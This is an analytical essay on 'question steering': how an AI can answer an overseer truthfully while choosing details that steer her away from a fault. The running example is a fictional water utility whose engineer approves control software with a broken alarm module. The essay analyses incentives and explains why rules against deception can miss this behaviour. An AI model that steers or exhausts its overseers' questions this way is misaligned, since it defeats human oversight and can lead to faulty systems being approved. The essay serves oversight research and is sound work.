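# How an honest AI system can steer the questions its human overseer asks

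## An honest AI and an overseer with few questions

People increasingly have to decide whether to accept work that AI systems have done, such as a piece of software or a plan for running a plant. They learn much of what they know about that work by questioning the system. The overseer is the person or panel that questions an AI system and then approves, refuses or corrects what it proposes. A system can answer all the overseer's questions truthfully and still influence which questions she asks. She may then approve something with a serious fault because she never asked about the part that contains it. Question steering means choosing what to say because of its effect on which questions the overseer asks next or stops asking.

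The questions the overseer asks, and their order, make up the question agenda. Usually nobody writes it in advance. It forms one question at a time, and each answer helps prompt the next question.

### Supervising a system that knows more

AI researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) credits an early definition to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 used the term to mean the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasizes supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), ordinary supervision breaks down when a system acts faster than a person can review its work or operates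 outside the reviewer's expertise. Proposed remedies include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. For software, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, in what it labels an opinion, that people stop trying to judge every change and instead judge the much shorter set of decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on people's ability to audit and monitor them. However, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

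The simplest form of oversight is to talk to the system, and Bowman and colleagues tested how well this works. They gave participants multiple-choice questions that were hard to answer unaided, plus a chat window to a language model that also made frequent mistakes. In one task, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words. That was far too little time to read it, so they had to use the model to find the relevant parts. Participants got 49% right on their own and 77% when they could question the model, while the model alone, in its best configuration, got 67%. The study was small, with results from four people per task after the researchers excluded one in each group who did suspiciously well unaided. Still, it is decent evidence that questioning an unreliable system can work better than either trusting it or ignoring it.

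The time limit seems to have changed how people questioned the AI. Conversations averaged 6.3 turns on the timed stories and 10.9 turns on a second task, a set of exam questions with no time limit. With the exam questions, participants learned to ask about each answer option separately and to reset the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. They mostly didn't do this with the stories, and the researchers suggest the time limit may be the reason.

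These participants did have one large advantage, because the question that mattered was always printed on the screen. Someone who has to approve a finished piece of work must work out for herself what to ask.

### The water utility

Suppose an AI system proposes new control software for a water utility. The software runs the pumps, opens the valves and alerts the operators when something goes wrong. An engineer must approve or refuse it this afternoon. She doesn't have time to check the code, but she can ask the AI four questions.

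Twenty topics bear on the decision, including cost, remote access, sensor calibration, backup power, chlorine dosing, the alarm logic and three others related to energy. Only the alarm logic has a fault. If a low-pressure alarm arrives while an operator is still acknowledging another alarm, the software discards it. The AI never lies, and a question on any topic reveals the truth about that topic, so a single question about the alarm logic would expose the fault. The utility and its engineer are fictional, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

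If she picked four of the 20 topics at random, she would find the fault 20% of the time. Each further question would add five percentage points, so she would need ten questions for an even chance.

The overseer chooses her questions herself instead of drawing them from a hat, and she starts with cost. The AI gives her the correct figure, then explains that the software will pay for itself mostly by saving on electricity, because it fills the hilltop reservoir at night, when power is cheap, and lets the water flow down by gravity during the day. This is true, and it is the most interesting thing she has heard all week, so she asks how large the savings will be, how the night schedule copes with a dry summer, and what happens if the electricity tariff changes. The AI answers all three questions truthfully. She has now used all her questions, and she signs.

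After the question about cost, nineteen topics remained. Three chosen at random would have included the alarm logic about 16% of the time (3 in 19), but the three she chose did not. Her loss could be greater than 16 percentage points, because an engineer doesn't choose topics at random. If she had planned to ask about alarms second, the passage about the reservoir kept her from a discovery she would otherwise have been certain to make.

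The same mechanism could have helped her. If the AI had added to its cost figure that most of the late spending went on rewriting the alarm logic, she would probably have asked about that next and found the fault. Any answer longer than a bare figure contains something that might catch her interest, so the AI's influence on which questions she asks is not in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong.

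The example deliberately makes a generous assumption, that a question always reveals the truth. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident, since they had little means of checking them. In the example, the engineer ends the afternoon with four correct beliefs about the software and no false ones about any topic she raised, yet the utility still receives software with the fault.

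### What an answer can change

An answer can influence which question the overseer asks next, which topics seem settled, and which faults the overseer thinks of. In the story above, only the effect on the next question was visible, and that effect is also the easiest of the three to observe in real products.

*ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?*, an article on the technology site TechRadar, describes a case close to the engineer's. Its writer asked ChatGPT what a heart-valve replacement involves and got an answer he considered perfect. ChatGPT then offered further topics, including celebrities who have had the operation, and noted that there are quite a few. He wanted to know who they were, and he warns that following such offers can take up half an hour.

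Layout matters too. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that people mostly ignored a health chatbot's clarifying questions, in large part because the replies were long and the questions had no consistent place in them. People engaged with the questions again in later versions, which had a fixed format and an interface that highlighted them. Here the AI was questioning the human, the reverse of the engineer's situation, but the results suggest that what a person says next depends on where things appear in a reply as well as on what the reply contains.

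The best comparison over a longer period is *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), which randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search (with Google's AI summaries removed) and keep a diary of how they did it. About a third of the ChatGPT diary entries described starting from a narrow query, compared with under 4% of the Google entries. Browsing without a specific aim appeared in 9% of the ChatGPT entries and 44% of the Google entries. One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each macronutrient a balanced meal should contain, got a meal plan and then an offer of a grocery list, and accepted the offer. A Google user with nearly the same question ended up reading the recommended ranges on a dietitian's blog.

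The diaries also bear on the second kind of influence. A settled question is one that the overseer has stopped investigating, whether or not the evidence warrants it. ChatGPT users mentioned checking a claim against another source in 3 of 98 entries, and Google users in 27 of 140. Yet the two groups finished their sessions satisfied about equally often, in 88% and 89% of entries. The ChatGPT users also scored lower on the final test, averaging 11.6 against 12.9, though a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.069). These results are tentative. Only 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of the 40 Google users completed the study, and Mittal and colleagues say that their diary counts suggest differences but do not measure them.

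When Bowman and colleagues pooled the participants' answers to the exam questions, the pooled answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time. Someone who is 99% sure of an answer is unlikely to ask another question about it.

At the water utility, this could happen without the AI bringing up electricity. While breaking down the cost, the AI might truthfully mention that the contractor spent sixty hours testing the alarms. The engineer then decides not to ask about the alarms and uses her questions on things that sound less thoroughly tested. Sixty hours of testing is some evidence that the alarms work, but far less than she would get by asking.

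Some faults never occur to the overseer. Her hypothesis set is the set of possible faults she has in mind while asking questions. After a conversation about savings, she may well consider that the savings might not appear or that the new schedule might wear out the pumps, but nothing in the conversation leads her to consider that the software might throw away an alarm.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that AI text can shape what people think of. The researchers analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short essay on whether social media is good for society. In most sessions, an AI assistant set up to favour one side kept suggesting how the text might continue. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. Part of this increase came from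 people accepting the suggested text, but the odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only what the writers had typed themselves. Even rejected suggestions could set the topic, because some writers stayed on it to argue back.

In interviews with 19 further participants, people mostly said they felt in control because they could always delete a suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment. This person judged the suggestions by whether they were true, and kept them because they "weren't wrong!" Bhat and colleagues compare this with Bernard Cohen's old observation that the press is less successful at telling people what to think than what to think about.

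It is uncertain how far this carries over to an engineer with a list of questions. The assistant was built on GPT-3, a model several generations old. It was designed to be opinionated, and it interrupted people in mid-sentence, which a chat system does not do. The researchers say their work is not strictly causal. Writing an essay also differs from looking for faults, and an experienced engineer already knows many failures to look for. Still, people's essay topics followed the suggestions on the screen, and it would be surprising if such suggestions had no effect on the questions people think up.

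Extra questions help more with some of the three kinds of influence than with others. If the engineer has twenty questions, the detour into electricity does no harm, because she still gets to the alarms eventually. But if she considers the alarms already covered, or if it never occurs to her that an alarm might have been discarded, she may stop asking before she has used all her questions.

### One transcript, several possible causes

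The transcript is consistent with three explanations for why the AI talked about the reservoir. The AI may have been steering deliberately, choosing the subject because it predicted that the engineer would follow it away from the alarm logic. Its training may have rewarded engaging replies, and this was one. Or electricity may be the main thing to know about the cost of this software, and a conscientious human consultant would have brought it up in the same words.

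This problem has already come up in arguments over real chatbots. In March 2026 users began to complain that ChatGPT was ending its answers with teasers, such as an offer to name the one thing doctors never think to check. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collected the complaints. Most users blamed GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released on 3 March, and many suspected a link with the company's plans to carry advertising. OpenAI's documentation described smoother conversations with fewer dead ends and didn't mention time spent or advertising. The company did not reply to the newspaper's questions. An update later reduced the teaser phrasing, according to a summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. The habit could therefore be corrected, but we can't tell from the teasers or their removal whether anyone had wanted them.

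Designers sometimes state why they want to influence a user's next question. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, prints the instructions behind the bot's suggested follow-up questions. The designers told the model to write six questions that would "pique the user's interest" so that people would want to keep using the chatbot. They were deliberately trying to shape the next question, though their aim was to keep people chatting and not to hide anything from them. Users would have seen only some friendly questions with emojis. In other cases, probably nobody intended to influence the user. Mittal and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's tendency to offer meal plans rather than principles is a by-product of training it for office workers, who often want a finished document.

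The engineer therefore can't tell from rereading the conversation whether the AI steered her. To find out, someone would need outside evidence, such as the AI's instructions, or its answers to the same cost question in many other cases, some with a fault in the alarms and some without. But she can see from rereading that she asked about four of the twenty topics, and that the alarm logic was not one of them.

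## What counts as steering a question

When we say that the passage about the reservoir influenced the engineer, we are comparing what happened with what would have happened if the AI had answered her question about cost differently. We call that other answer the baseline answer. Nobody can predict her next question with certainty after either answer, so we compare probabilities. An answer's influence on the next question is the difference between the probabilities of the possible next questions after that answer and their probabilities after the baseline answer.

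Take the bare cost figure as the baseline. Suppose that after hearing only the figure, the engineer would ask about the alarms with a probability of 30%, about energy with 20% and about something else with 50%. After the passage about the reservoir, the probabilities are 5%, 60% and 35%. The total variation distance sums up the difference in one number, by adding the changes without their signs and halving the total:

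½ × (|5 − 30| + |60 − 20| + |35 − 50|) = ½ × (25 + 40 + 15) = 40%

Without the halving, every shift would count twice, because each point energy gains comes from another topic. If 100 engineers like her could live through both afternoons, we should expect at least 40 to ask about a different topic the second time.

The distance measures the size of the influence but not whether it helps. If the AI had instead mentioned the late rewriting of the alarm logic, the probabilities might have become 70% for alarms, 5% for energy and 25% for the rest. That is also a distance of 40%, but the influence would lead her towards the fault. We can see the harm in the original answer only by looking separately at the probability of a question about alarms, which fell by 25 percentage points.

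The list of possible next questions should also include asking nothing more, since an answer can end the questioning. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. In it, 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. The people who had answered the assistant's questions wrote fewer follow-up requests than the other half and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. The comparison is imperfect because their recommendations were also fitted to the preferences they had just given, so some of them may have made fewer requests because they liked what they got.

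### No answer is neutral

An obvious objection is that every answer influences what the engineer asks next, so there is no reason to treat one answer as neutral and blame the AI for departing from it. A bare figure might lead her to think there is nothing more to know about the cost, and a refusal to answer would probably make her ask about little else. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which even explanations and sources, which careful people recommend adding to an answer, reduced people's willingness to ask follow-up questions.

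The objection is right that the amount of influence depends on the baseline. With invented but plausible numbers for the engineer, the same answer can look almost harmless or overwhelming:

| Baseline | Alarms next | Energy next | Other next | Distance from the actual 5%, 60%, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare cost figure | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Her own plan to ask about alarms next | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
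| The AI's usual answer about cost | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| The AI's answer about the same software with the fault repaired | 30% | 25% | 45% | 35% |

The engineer's own plan is useful because she can write it down before the conversation starts. But people ask questions to learn, and an engineer who never changes her plan in response to an answer is wasting her time. A comparison with the AI's usual answer would expose a sudden change in its behaviour but would miss a habit. If the AI talks about energy savings to everyone who asks about cost, the 10% in the table understates a large and regular influence.

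Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, use a different baseline. In their mathematical model, a person and an AI assistant share a goal but see different parts of the situation. The assistant interferes with what the person observes if it could have done something else that had the same effect on the world and gave her strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it without knowing the facts, as one can produce a redacted letter from the full letter. This definition is exact and doesn't require anyone to say which answer is normal, but it is very demanding. In the water utility example, the AI interfered because an answer that mentioned both the reservoir and the rewritten alarm logic would have been more informative than the one the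 engineer got. By the same reasoning, any answer that left out something the AI knew would count as interference.

None of these baselines is correct for every purpose, but I don't think that makes the definition wrong. A drug's measured effect also depends on whether the trial compares it with a placebo or an older drug, but this doesn't mean that drugs have no effects. The bare answer is the most practical baseline for measuring the size of an influence because anyone can reproduce it. The repaired software is the better comparison for someone who suspects the AI. A good adviser would also answer differently when there is a fault, but in a way that made a question about the alarms more likely, so if the AI brings up the reservoir mainly when the alarms are broken, that needs explaining.

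### Choosing an answer for its effect

Influence becomes steering when the AI chose the answer because of its effect on later questions. "Because" is hard to apply to a machine, but *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

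Suppose the engineer were guaranteed to ask about energy next even if the AI gave her only the cost figure. If giving only the figure would then serve the AI just as well, it was steering. If the AI would still do better by explaining the savings, for instance because its training rewards complete explanations, then at least part of its reason was something other than steering. An action can have several reasons, and Ward and colleagues allow for this. If giving only the figure would serve the AI as well only once both the explanation and the change of topic were guaranteed, the AI intended both.

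Their definition excludes side effects, even ones the agent foresaw. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have lit the fire even if the car had been doomed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. Likewise, an AI that foresees the engineer's detour but is indifferent to it is not steering. Some people will find this too lenient, and lawyers have a notion of indirect intent that covers nearly certain side effects. The engineer loses the same three questions whether or not the AI intended the detour, which is a good reason to measure influence even where nobody can establish intent.

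Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that relies only on behaviour, which they use on language models. Someone could truthfully tell the AI that the engineer has already decided what her remaining questions will be, and see whether it stops mentioning the reservoir. If it does, that is evidence of steering but not proof, since the AI might take the settled list as a sign that she is in a hurry. The behavioural version agrees with the original definition only for an agent that keeps choosing optimally when circumstances change, which today's models often fail to do.

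### When an AI has a reason to steer

Whether the AI gains from steering depends on its reward. The AI's answer affects the engineer's next question, which determines what the AI tells her next. That shapes her belief about the software, which leads to her decision. If training rewards the AI whenever an overseer approves its work, its first answer therefore affects its reward.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of reason an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the AI's answer could change only the next question. If that change would alter the reward the AI can expect from its best answer, the AI has an incentive to control the next question.

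To calculate this with the earlier numbers, suppose the engineer has only one question left and approves the software unless she asks about the alarms. After reading the passage about the reservoir, she asks about them 5% of the time, so the AI gets approval 95% of the time. Now suppose she still reads the passage but chooses her question as she would have after the bare figure. She then asks about the alarms 30% of the time, and approval drops to 70%. The AI therefore gains 25 percentage points through its effect on her question alone.

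Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to influence something exactly when a causal path leads from the agent's decision through that thing to its reward. An AI that affects its overseer's next question can therefore have an incentive to steer it only if the question in turn affects the AI's reward. In their example, an algorithm recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts change people's opinions, and opinions change what people click on, so the algorithm may have an incentive to change opinions. Changing what the reward depends on can remove the path, and therefore the incentive.

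If a grader scores every answer in the conversation, rewarding the AI for truthful answers instead of for approvals would still give it an incentive to steer the engineer's questions. Some questions are easier to answer correctly than others, so the AI could score higher by leading the engineer towards the easy ones.

*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method for training a model to collaborate better over a whole task. The method simulates how a conversation might continue after different replies and rewards each reply for its estimated effect on the later turns. Those turns include what the user says next, so by design the reward depends partly on how a reply affects the user's questions.

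A path on its own is weak evidence about any particular system. It doesn't show how strong the incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, or whether training has taught the model to act on that incentive.

### The question under discussion

Philosophers of language have a theory of how one remark can change what a conversation is about. In *Information structure in discourse*, the linguist Roberts (2012) treats conversation as a game in which the players try to find out together how things are. When they accept a question, it becomes the question under discussion, and they pursue it until they have answered it or found that they can't. To find out who ate what, they may first ask what Hilary ate, and then whether Hilary ate bagels. Roberts models these questions as a stack. Each new question goes on top, has to help answer the ones below it, and comes off once the players have answered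 it.

The question of whether to approve the software is at the bottom of the engineer's stack. She adds the question about cost, the AI answers it, and it comes off the stack. Her next question could be about any of the remaining nineteen topics, because they all bear on approval. Roberts holds that people's practical goals usually guide this choice and that some strategies are better than others, but that a poor strategy breaks no rule of conversation.

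The AI then explains how the software will pay for itself, which the engineer hadn't asked. In Roberts's theory, people often respond to questions that nobody has spoken aloud. If a remark presupposes a question and nobody objects, everyone carries on as if they had accepted the question all along. So energy costs become the question under discussion without anyone asking about them. The engineer could have complained that the AI was changing the subject if it had started on the history of the reservoir's architecture, but energy costs are relevant to whether she should approve the software.

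With the stack, we can also say precisely when an overseer has settled a question too early. In Roberts's model, a question comes off the stack when the information the speakers share implies an answer, or when they find they can't answer it for now. When the engineer hears about the sixty hours of alarm testing, she takes the question about the alarms off her stack, although neither has happened.

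### Lying, evasion and flooding

The philosopher Stokke, in *Lying and Misleading in Discourse*, uses Roberts's theory to separate lying from misleading. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, and Stokke argues that what a person asserts depends on the question under discussion. In one of his stories, Doris once insulted her boss, Sean, at a party. Sean took it lightly, they stayed friends, and she later lost her job in a round of cuts. Her resentful ex-husband is asked why she lost her job and replies that she insulted Sean at a party. That is a lie. If the question had been how she gets on with Sean, the same words would only have been misleading, because he could still add that the two are friends. (In *Deceiving without answering*, van Elswyk raises two objections to making what a speaker says depend on the question in this way.)

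Stokke describes misleading as disrupting the search for how things are. Speakers keep track of the possibilities that are still open, and each answer rules some of them out. The ex-husband gets his listener to rule out the true possibility. The AI doesn't do this to the engineer. After its four truthful answers, the possibility that the software discards alarms is still open, but she has never looked into it. Her search has gone badly, so Stokke's description could be stretched to cover her case. But he explains it with cases in which a speaker conveys something the speaker believes to be false, and steering doesn't require that.

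Evasion leaves the question unanswered. Stokke recounts the perjury case of Samuel Bronston. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a large personal account in Switzerland. The US Supreme Court decided that a merely misleading statement is not perjury. A listener can catch this kind of evasion by comparing the reply with the question. That check doesn't help the engineer, because the AI did give her the cost she asked for.

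Flooding someone with detail makes the answer itself hard to use. If the AI had replied with ninety pages of invoices, they would have included the cost, but the engineer might not have found it. Flooding becomes steering if the AI chooses the ninety pages because reading them will leave her no time for another question.

### Hard cases

A doctor discharges a patient after an operation and tells her to watch for swelling in the calf but not to worry about the bruising. Her next question is about her calf, not the bruising. The doctor chose those words to have this effect, so this is steering by the definition. I think it should count, because "steering" is a neutral term and we couldn't exclude good advice without deciding in advance which questions matter.

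The doctor's advice is honest guidance because it would work just as well if she gave her reason aloud. A patient who hears that a swollen calf can mean a blood clot will watch it more closely. But if the AI told the engineer that it had mentioned the reservoir to keep her from asking about the alarms, she would ask about them at once. Openly offered next steps often pass this test too. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes an assistant that helped blind and low-vision people learn to read statistical charts. The assistant ended one reply by offering to explain the median, the spread or how to compare groups, and the participant accepted. Such an offer's only purpose is to affect what the person asks next, and everyone can see that.

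An answer can also influence later questions by accident. Suppose the AI names the contractor who wrote the software, and the engineer happens to have worked there. She uses her remaining questions to ask about former colleagues. The answer had a large influence on her questions, but the AI couldn't have foreseen that, so it didn't steer her.

Habits that come from training are harder to classify, because both the model and the training process select behaviour. A model may bring up cheerful topics whenever anyone asks about cost, and continue to do so when it can't affect the next question. Under the behavioural test, this isn't steering. But perhaps the model has the habit only because, during training, overseers who heard about cheerful topics asked fewer awkward questions and approved more work. In that case, the training process selected the habit for its effect on questions, although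 no developer wanted that and the model doesn't calculate the effect. I'd count this as steering, since the effect on overseers' questions explains why the habit exists.

The findings of Zheng and colleagues suggest a possible case of influence without steering. The assistant's questions left people more satisfied and less inclined to check, so a developer who rewarded satisfaction might reinforce the habit of asking such questions. If people are satisfied because they feel understood, the loss of checking is a side effect and the assistant isn't steering. If they are satisfied partly because they were spared the checking, it is less clear whether this counts as steering. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

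The last case is an AI that means well and wants to save the overseer's time. Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps may have good reason to restrict what she sees. In one of their examples, a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant can see that some are incompatible with her system. If it can't tell her, its best move is to hide them from the list. In another, she has to choose between two settings and can read either a full manual or a short summary that identifies only which setting is better. She makes more mistakes when the difference between the settings looks small, and she sometimes learns from the manual that it is. With the numbers they use, she picks the worse setting about 13% of the time with the manual and about 2% of the time with the summary.

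Hiding things this way doesn't necessarily give her false beliefs. If she knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than she would have from the full one. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows how the assistant decides what to show can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that her confidence in them matches how often such beliefs turn out true. She may be less certain than she could have been, which is why they call this interference rather than deception. But the engineer doesn't know how her AI decides what to mention.

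Steering can lose information even when the AI means well. Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a person and an assistant each know something about a set of products that the other doesn't. The assistant could pass on what it knew by hiding some products, but this destroyed information that only the person would have had. Similarly, the AI at the water utility might honestly believe that the alarm logic is fine and move the conversation to energy to save the engineer time. But she may know that her operators get several alarms a minute in a storm, and if the conversation had reached the alarms, she might have asked what happens to the second alarm.

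## Why rules against deception can leave it permitted

An anti-deception constraint is a rule or training objective that forbids an AI from stating falsehoods or causing false beliefs. A developer could impose one on the water utility's AI and enforce it perfectly, and the engineer could still sign off on software that discards alarms.

Someone enforcing a rule against deception checks what the AI said or what people came to believe because of it. What the AI says depends mostly on what the overseer asks, since a question about cost produces statements about cost. An entirely true answer can change what she asks next, as the passage about the reservoir did. The AI can therefore follow the rule in every answer and still leave the overseer less informed about her decision than other, equally truthful answers would have.

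Newspapers have the same problem. A fact-checker can approve every sentence in a profile of a mayor even if the profile never mentions that she is on trial for fraud. He has done his job properly, because he only had to check what the profile says.

The argument shows only that steering can escape a rule against deception. Whether it does escape depends on how much the rule covers.

### Four rules, from narrow to broad

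The narrowest rule forbids the AI to state anything false. It is also the easiest to enforce, because anyone with access to the software can compare the AI's statements with the facts. Everything the AI told the engineer was true, so it followed this rule. It would have followed the rule even if it had talked about the reservoir only to keep her away from the alarms.

A broader rule forbids the AI to say anything with the intention of causing a false belief, which covers misleading truths as well as lies. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception similarly, as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. Whether the engineer's AI broke this rule depends on what it needed from her. If she had to believe the alarm logic worked before she would approve, and the AI knew it didn't, then the AI intended a false belief as a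 means to her approval. But the AI may have needed only for her to run out of questions. She could then sign without any opinion about the alarms, and the AI would have followed the rule.

Later work has revised this definition in two directions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes it more demanding by requiring both an output that misrepresents what the system knows and an intention to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. An accurate account of electricity savings doesn't misrepresent the savings, so this definition doesn't seem to cover the reservoir passage, whatever the AI intended.

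Shkolnikov wants strict conditions because investigators can easily see an intention where there is none. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit or hide this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will make the trade and hide it, though nothing in the program selected hiding for its effect on anyone. To find out whether a real model favours a falsehood because it misleads, he proposes checking whether the model favours it more when misleading someone would bring an advantage.

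*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) instead drops intention altogether. Following earlier behavioural definitions, it counts an agent as deceptive if the agent systematically tries to make another agent believe something false, including through framing or omission. "Systematically" here means that the behaviour is directed at a goal and isn't random. Investigators then don't have to guess at intentions, but they still have to find a false proposition that the AI was trying to get across.

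A developer could avoid that search by measuring the overseer's accuracy instead, and forbidding any loss of it on the questions she asked. Suppose someone tests the engineer afterwards on the cost, the savings, the dry summer and the tariff. She would get everything right after any conversation, because a question in this example always reveals the truth. The test therefore can't show whether she found the fault.

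Researchers who classify human conversations sometimes draw the same boundary. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted 29,480 clips from films and social-deduction games by how the speaker handled information. A speaker who gives part of the requested information but holds back an important fact is selectively withholding, and one who gives none of it is evading. In both cases, the current exchange determines what the speaker should have disclosed. The engineer asked about cost and got a complete answer about cost, so the AI's reply would probably belong in their most open category, active full disclosure.

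The broadest rule forbids any loss on the questions that matter to the decision, whether or not the overseer asked them. Here the AI finally fails, though a careless way of scoring could hide it. Take the earlier case in which the engineer has one question left, and suppose she assumes that any topic she hasn't asked about is fine. She is then right about nineteen of the twenty topics, whatever happens. She is right about the alarms only if she asks, which she does 5% of the time after the reservoir passage and 30% of the time after the bare cost figure. Her expected score is therefore 19.05 out of 20 in one case and 19.30 in the other:

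19.30 / 20 − 19.05 / 20 = 96.5% − 95.25% = 1.25 percentage points

Most people reading a results sheet would ignore a difference that small, even though the chance that she approves the faulty software rises from 70% to 95%. A useful score would have to give the alarms much more weight than topics that couldn't change her decision.

Applying this rule takes a lot of work, because someone has to list the questions that matter and choose a baseline answer. If the engineer had had such a list, she would have used it that afternoon. The rule also penalises accidents, such as mentioning the contractor who used to employ the engineer. It comes close to a duty to volunteer, which is an obligation to disclose what matters to the decision without being asked.

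A developer choosing among these rules has to accept more difficult checks in exchange for broader coverage. An investigator needs only the software and the transcript to find a false statement, but needs to run experiments on the AI to show what it intended. Showing that unasked questions led to a loss is harder still, because the investigator has to estimate how a conversation that never took place would have gone.

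### The engineer's false belief

The engineer does leave the conversation wrongly believing that the software is sound. One might say that the AI helped to cause this false belief, so an ordinary rule against causing false beliefs forbids what it did after all.

In 1977, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished between causing a false belief and letting one continue. Suppose a traveller wrongly thinks his train leaves from platform 4. A stranger who told him so caused the belief, while one who merely overhears him mention platform 4 and keeps quiet lets it continue.

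Perhaps the engineer already believed that the software was sound because the contractor has a good reputation. If the AI had given her only the cost and she had never got round to the alarms, it would have let her belief continue, which a rule against causing false beliefs allows. But the AI did more than keep quiet, like a stranger who sees the traveller listening for the platform announcement and starts a conversation so that he misses it. Chisholm and Feehan counted helping a false belief persist as something a deceiver does, not a mere omission.

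The objection therefore succeeds if the rule covers beliefs that the AI helps maintain, and if the engineer would otherwise have asked about the alarms. Nobody can know in a particular case whether the engineer would have asked. Of 100 engineers with one question left, about 70 would have kept their false belief even if the AI had given only the figure. Including the reservoir passage would lead about 25 more to keep it, but nobody can identify which ones.

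The objection is stronger if she arrived with no opinion and formed one from the AI's answers. She looked into four topics, found all four in good order, and concluded that the rest were probably fine. The answers were her evidence, so they caused a new false belief. Her reasoning would have been sensible if she alone had picked the topics, but the AI had helped pick them. The remark about sixty hours of testing is an even clearer case, because if she concludes from it that the alarms work, her false belief can be traced to a single sentence.

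But she may also sign without holding any false belief, and then the objection does not apply. An experienced engineer with a deadline might think that she has checked four topics out of twenty, that the others have perhaps a one in five chance of containing a fault, and that the old software is worse. Her beliefs could be well calibrated even though she knows less than she could have. An AI that gains from approvals and faces a well-enforced rule against causing false beliefs would do best to leave its overseers slightly unsure and with no questions left.

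### Bronston and the questioner's burden

American judges have had to decide which of these rules should apply to human witnesses. The film producer Samuel Bronston gave his evasive answer about Swiss bank accounts in 1966, after his company had sought an arrangement with its creditors. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no, which was true by then. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston answered about the company's account instead, and the lawyer moved on to whether anyone held Swiss accounts on his behalf. Bronston had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000.

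A jury convicted him of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. It held that a half-truth is perjury if it implies a lie and the witness deliberately gives it in place of a proper answer, which is close to the rule against intending a false belief. In 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously chose the narrower rule. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the perjury statute covers a witness who states what he doesn't believe, but not one who merely implies it. A lawyer should notice an answer that doesn't fit the question, and one more question would have settled the matter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, the jury therefore considers only whether the witness believed his answer was true, not whether he meant it to mislead.

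Burger had two practical reasons. Juries would have to guess whether a witness had given a true answer in order to divert the questioner, and witnesses who feared such guesses might be reluctant to testify. The first reason applies to an AI too, since its intentions are at least as hard to establish. The second doesn't, because nobody needs to worry about deterring an AI from testifying. However, an AI penalized for everything it leaves out might learn to add so many warnings to every answer that the answers would be no help to someone with only an afternoon to decide.

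Burger's argument relies on Bronston's evasion being in the answer itself, because he expects the lawyer to notice that it doesn't match the question and press further. He was less comfortable with the trial judge's example of a man who went into a shop fifty times in a day and, when asked how often, said five. Burger called the man's answer hardly comparable with Bronston's, writing that it responds to the question and "contains nothing to alert the questioner". He also doubted that it was true. The cost answer at the water utility is true, complete and on the subject, so the engineer has even less to alert her than the man's questioner does.

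American law treats fraud more severely than evasive testimony, including fraud committed by selecting true statements to create a false impression. The commentary Burger quotes in a footnote to the opinion explains that a fraudster chooses and arranges the statements himself, whereas in court the lawyers and the presiding officer largely control how much comes out. The engineer asks all the questions, so formally she is in the lawyer's position. But if the AI's answers influence what she asks, the AI partly controls how much comes out. The reason for leniency towards witnesses therefore applies to the AI only to the extent that she chooses her own questions.

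The table applies the four rules to Bronston's answer and to two versions of the reservoir passage. In one version, the AI knows about the fault and wants to keep the engineer from finding it. In the other, it explains savings only out of habit. The Bronston column assumes that he meant to mislead, as the jury found.

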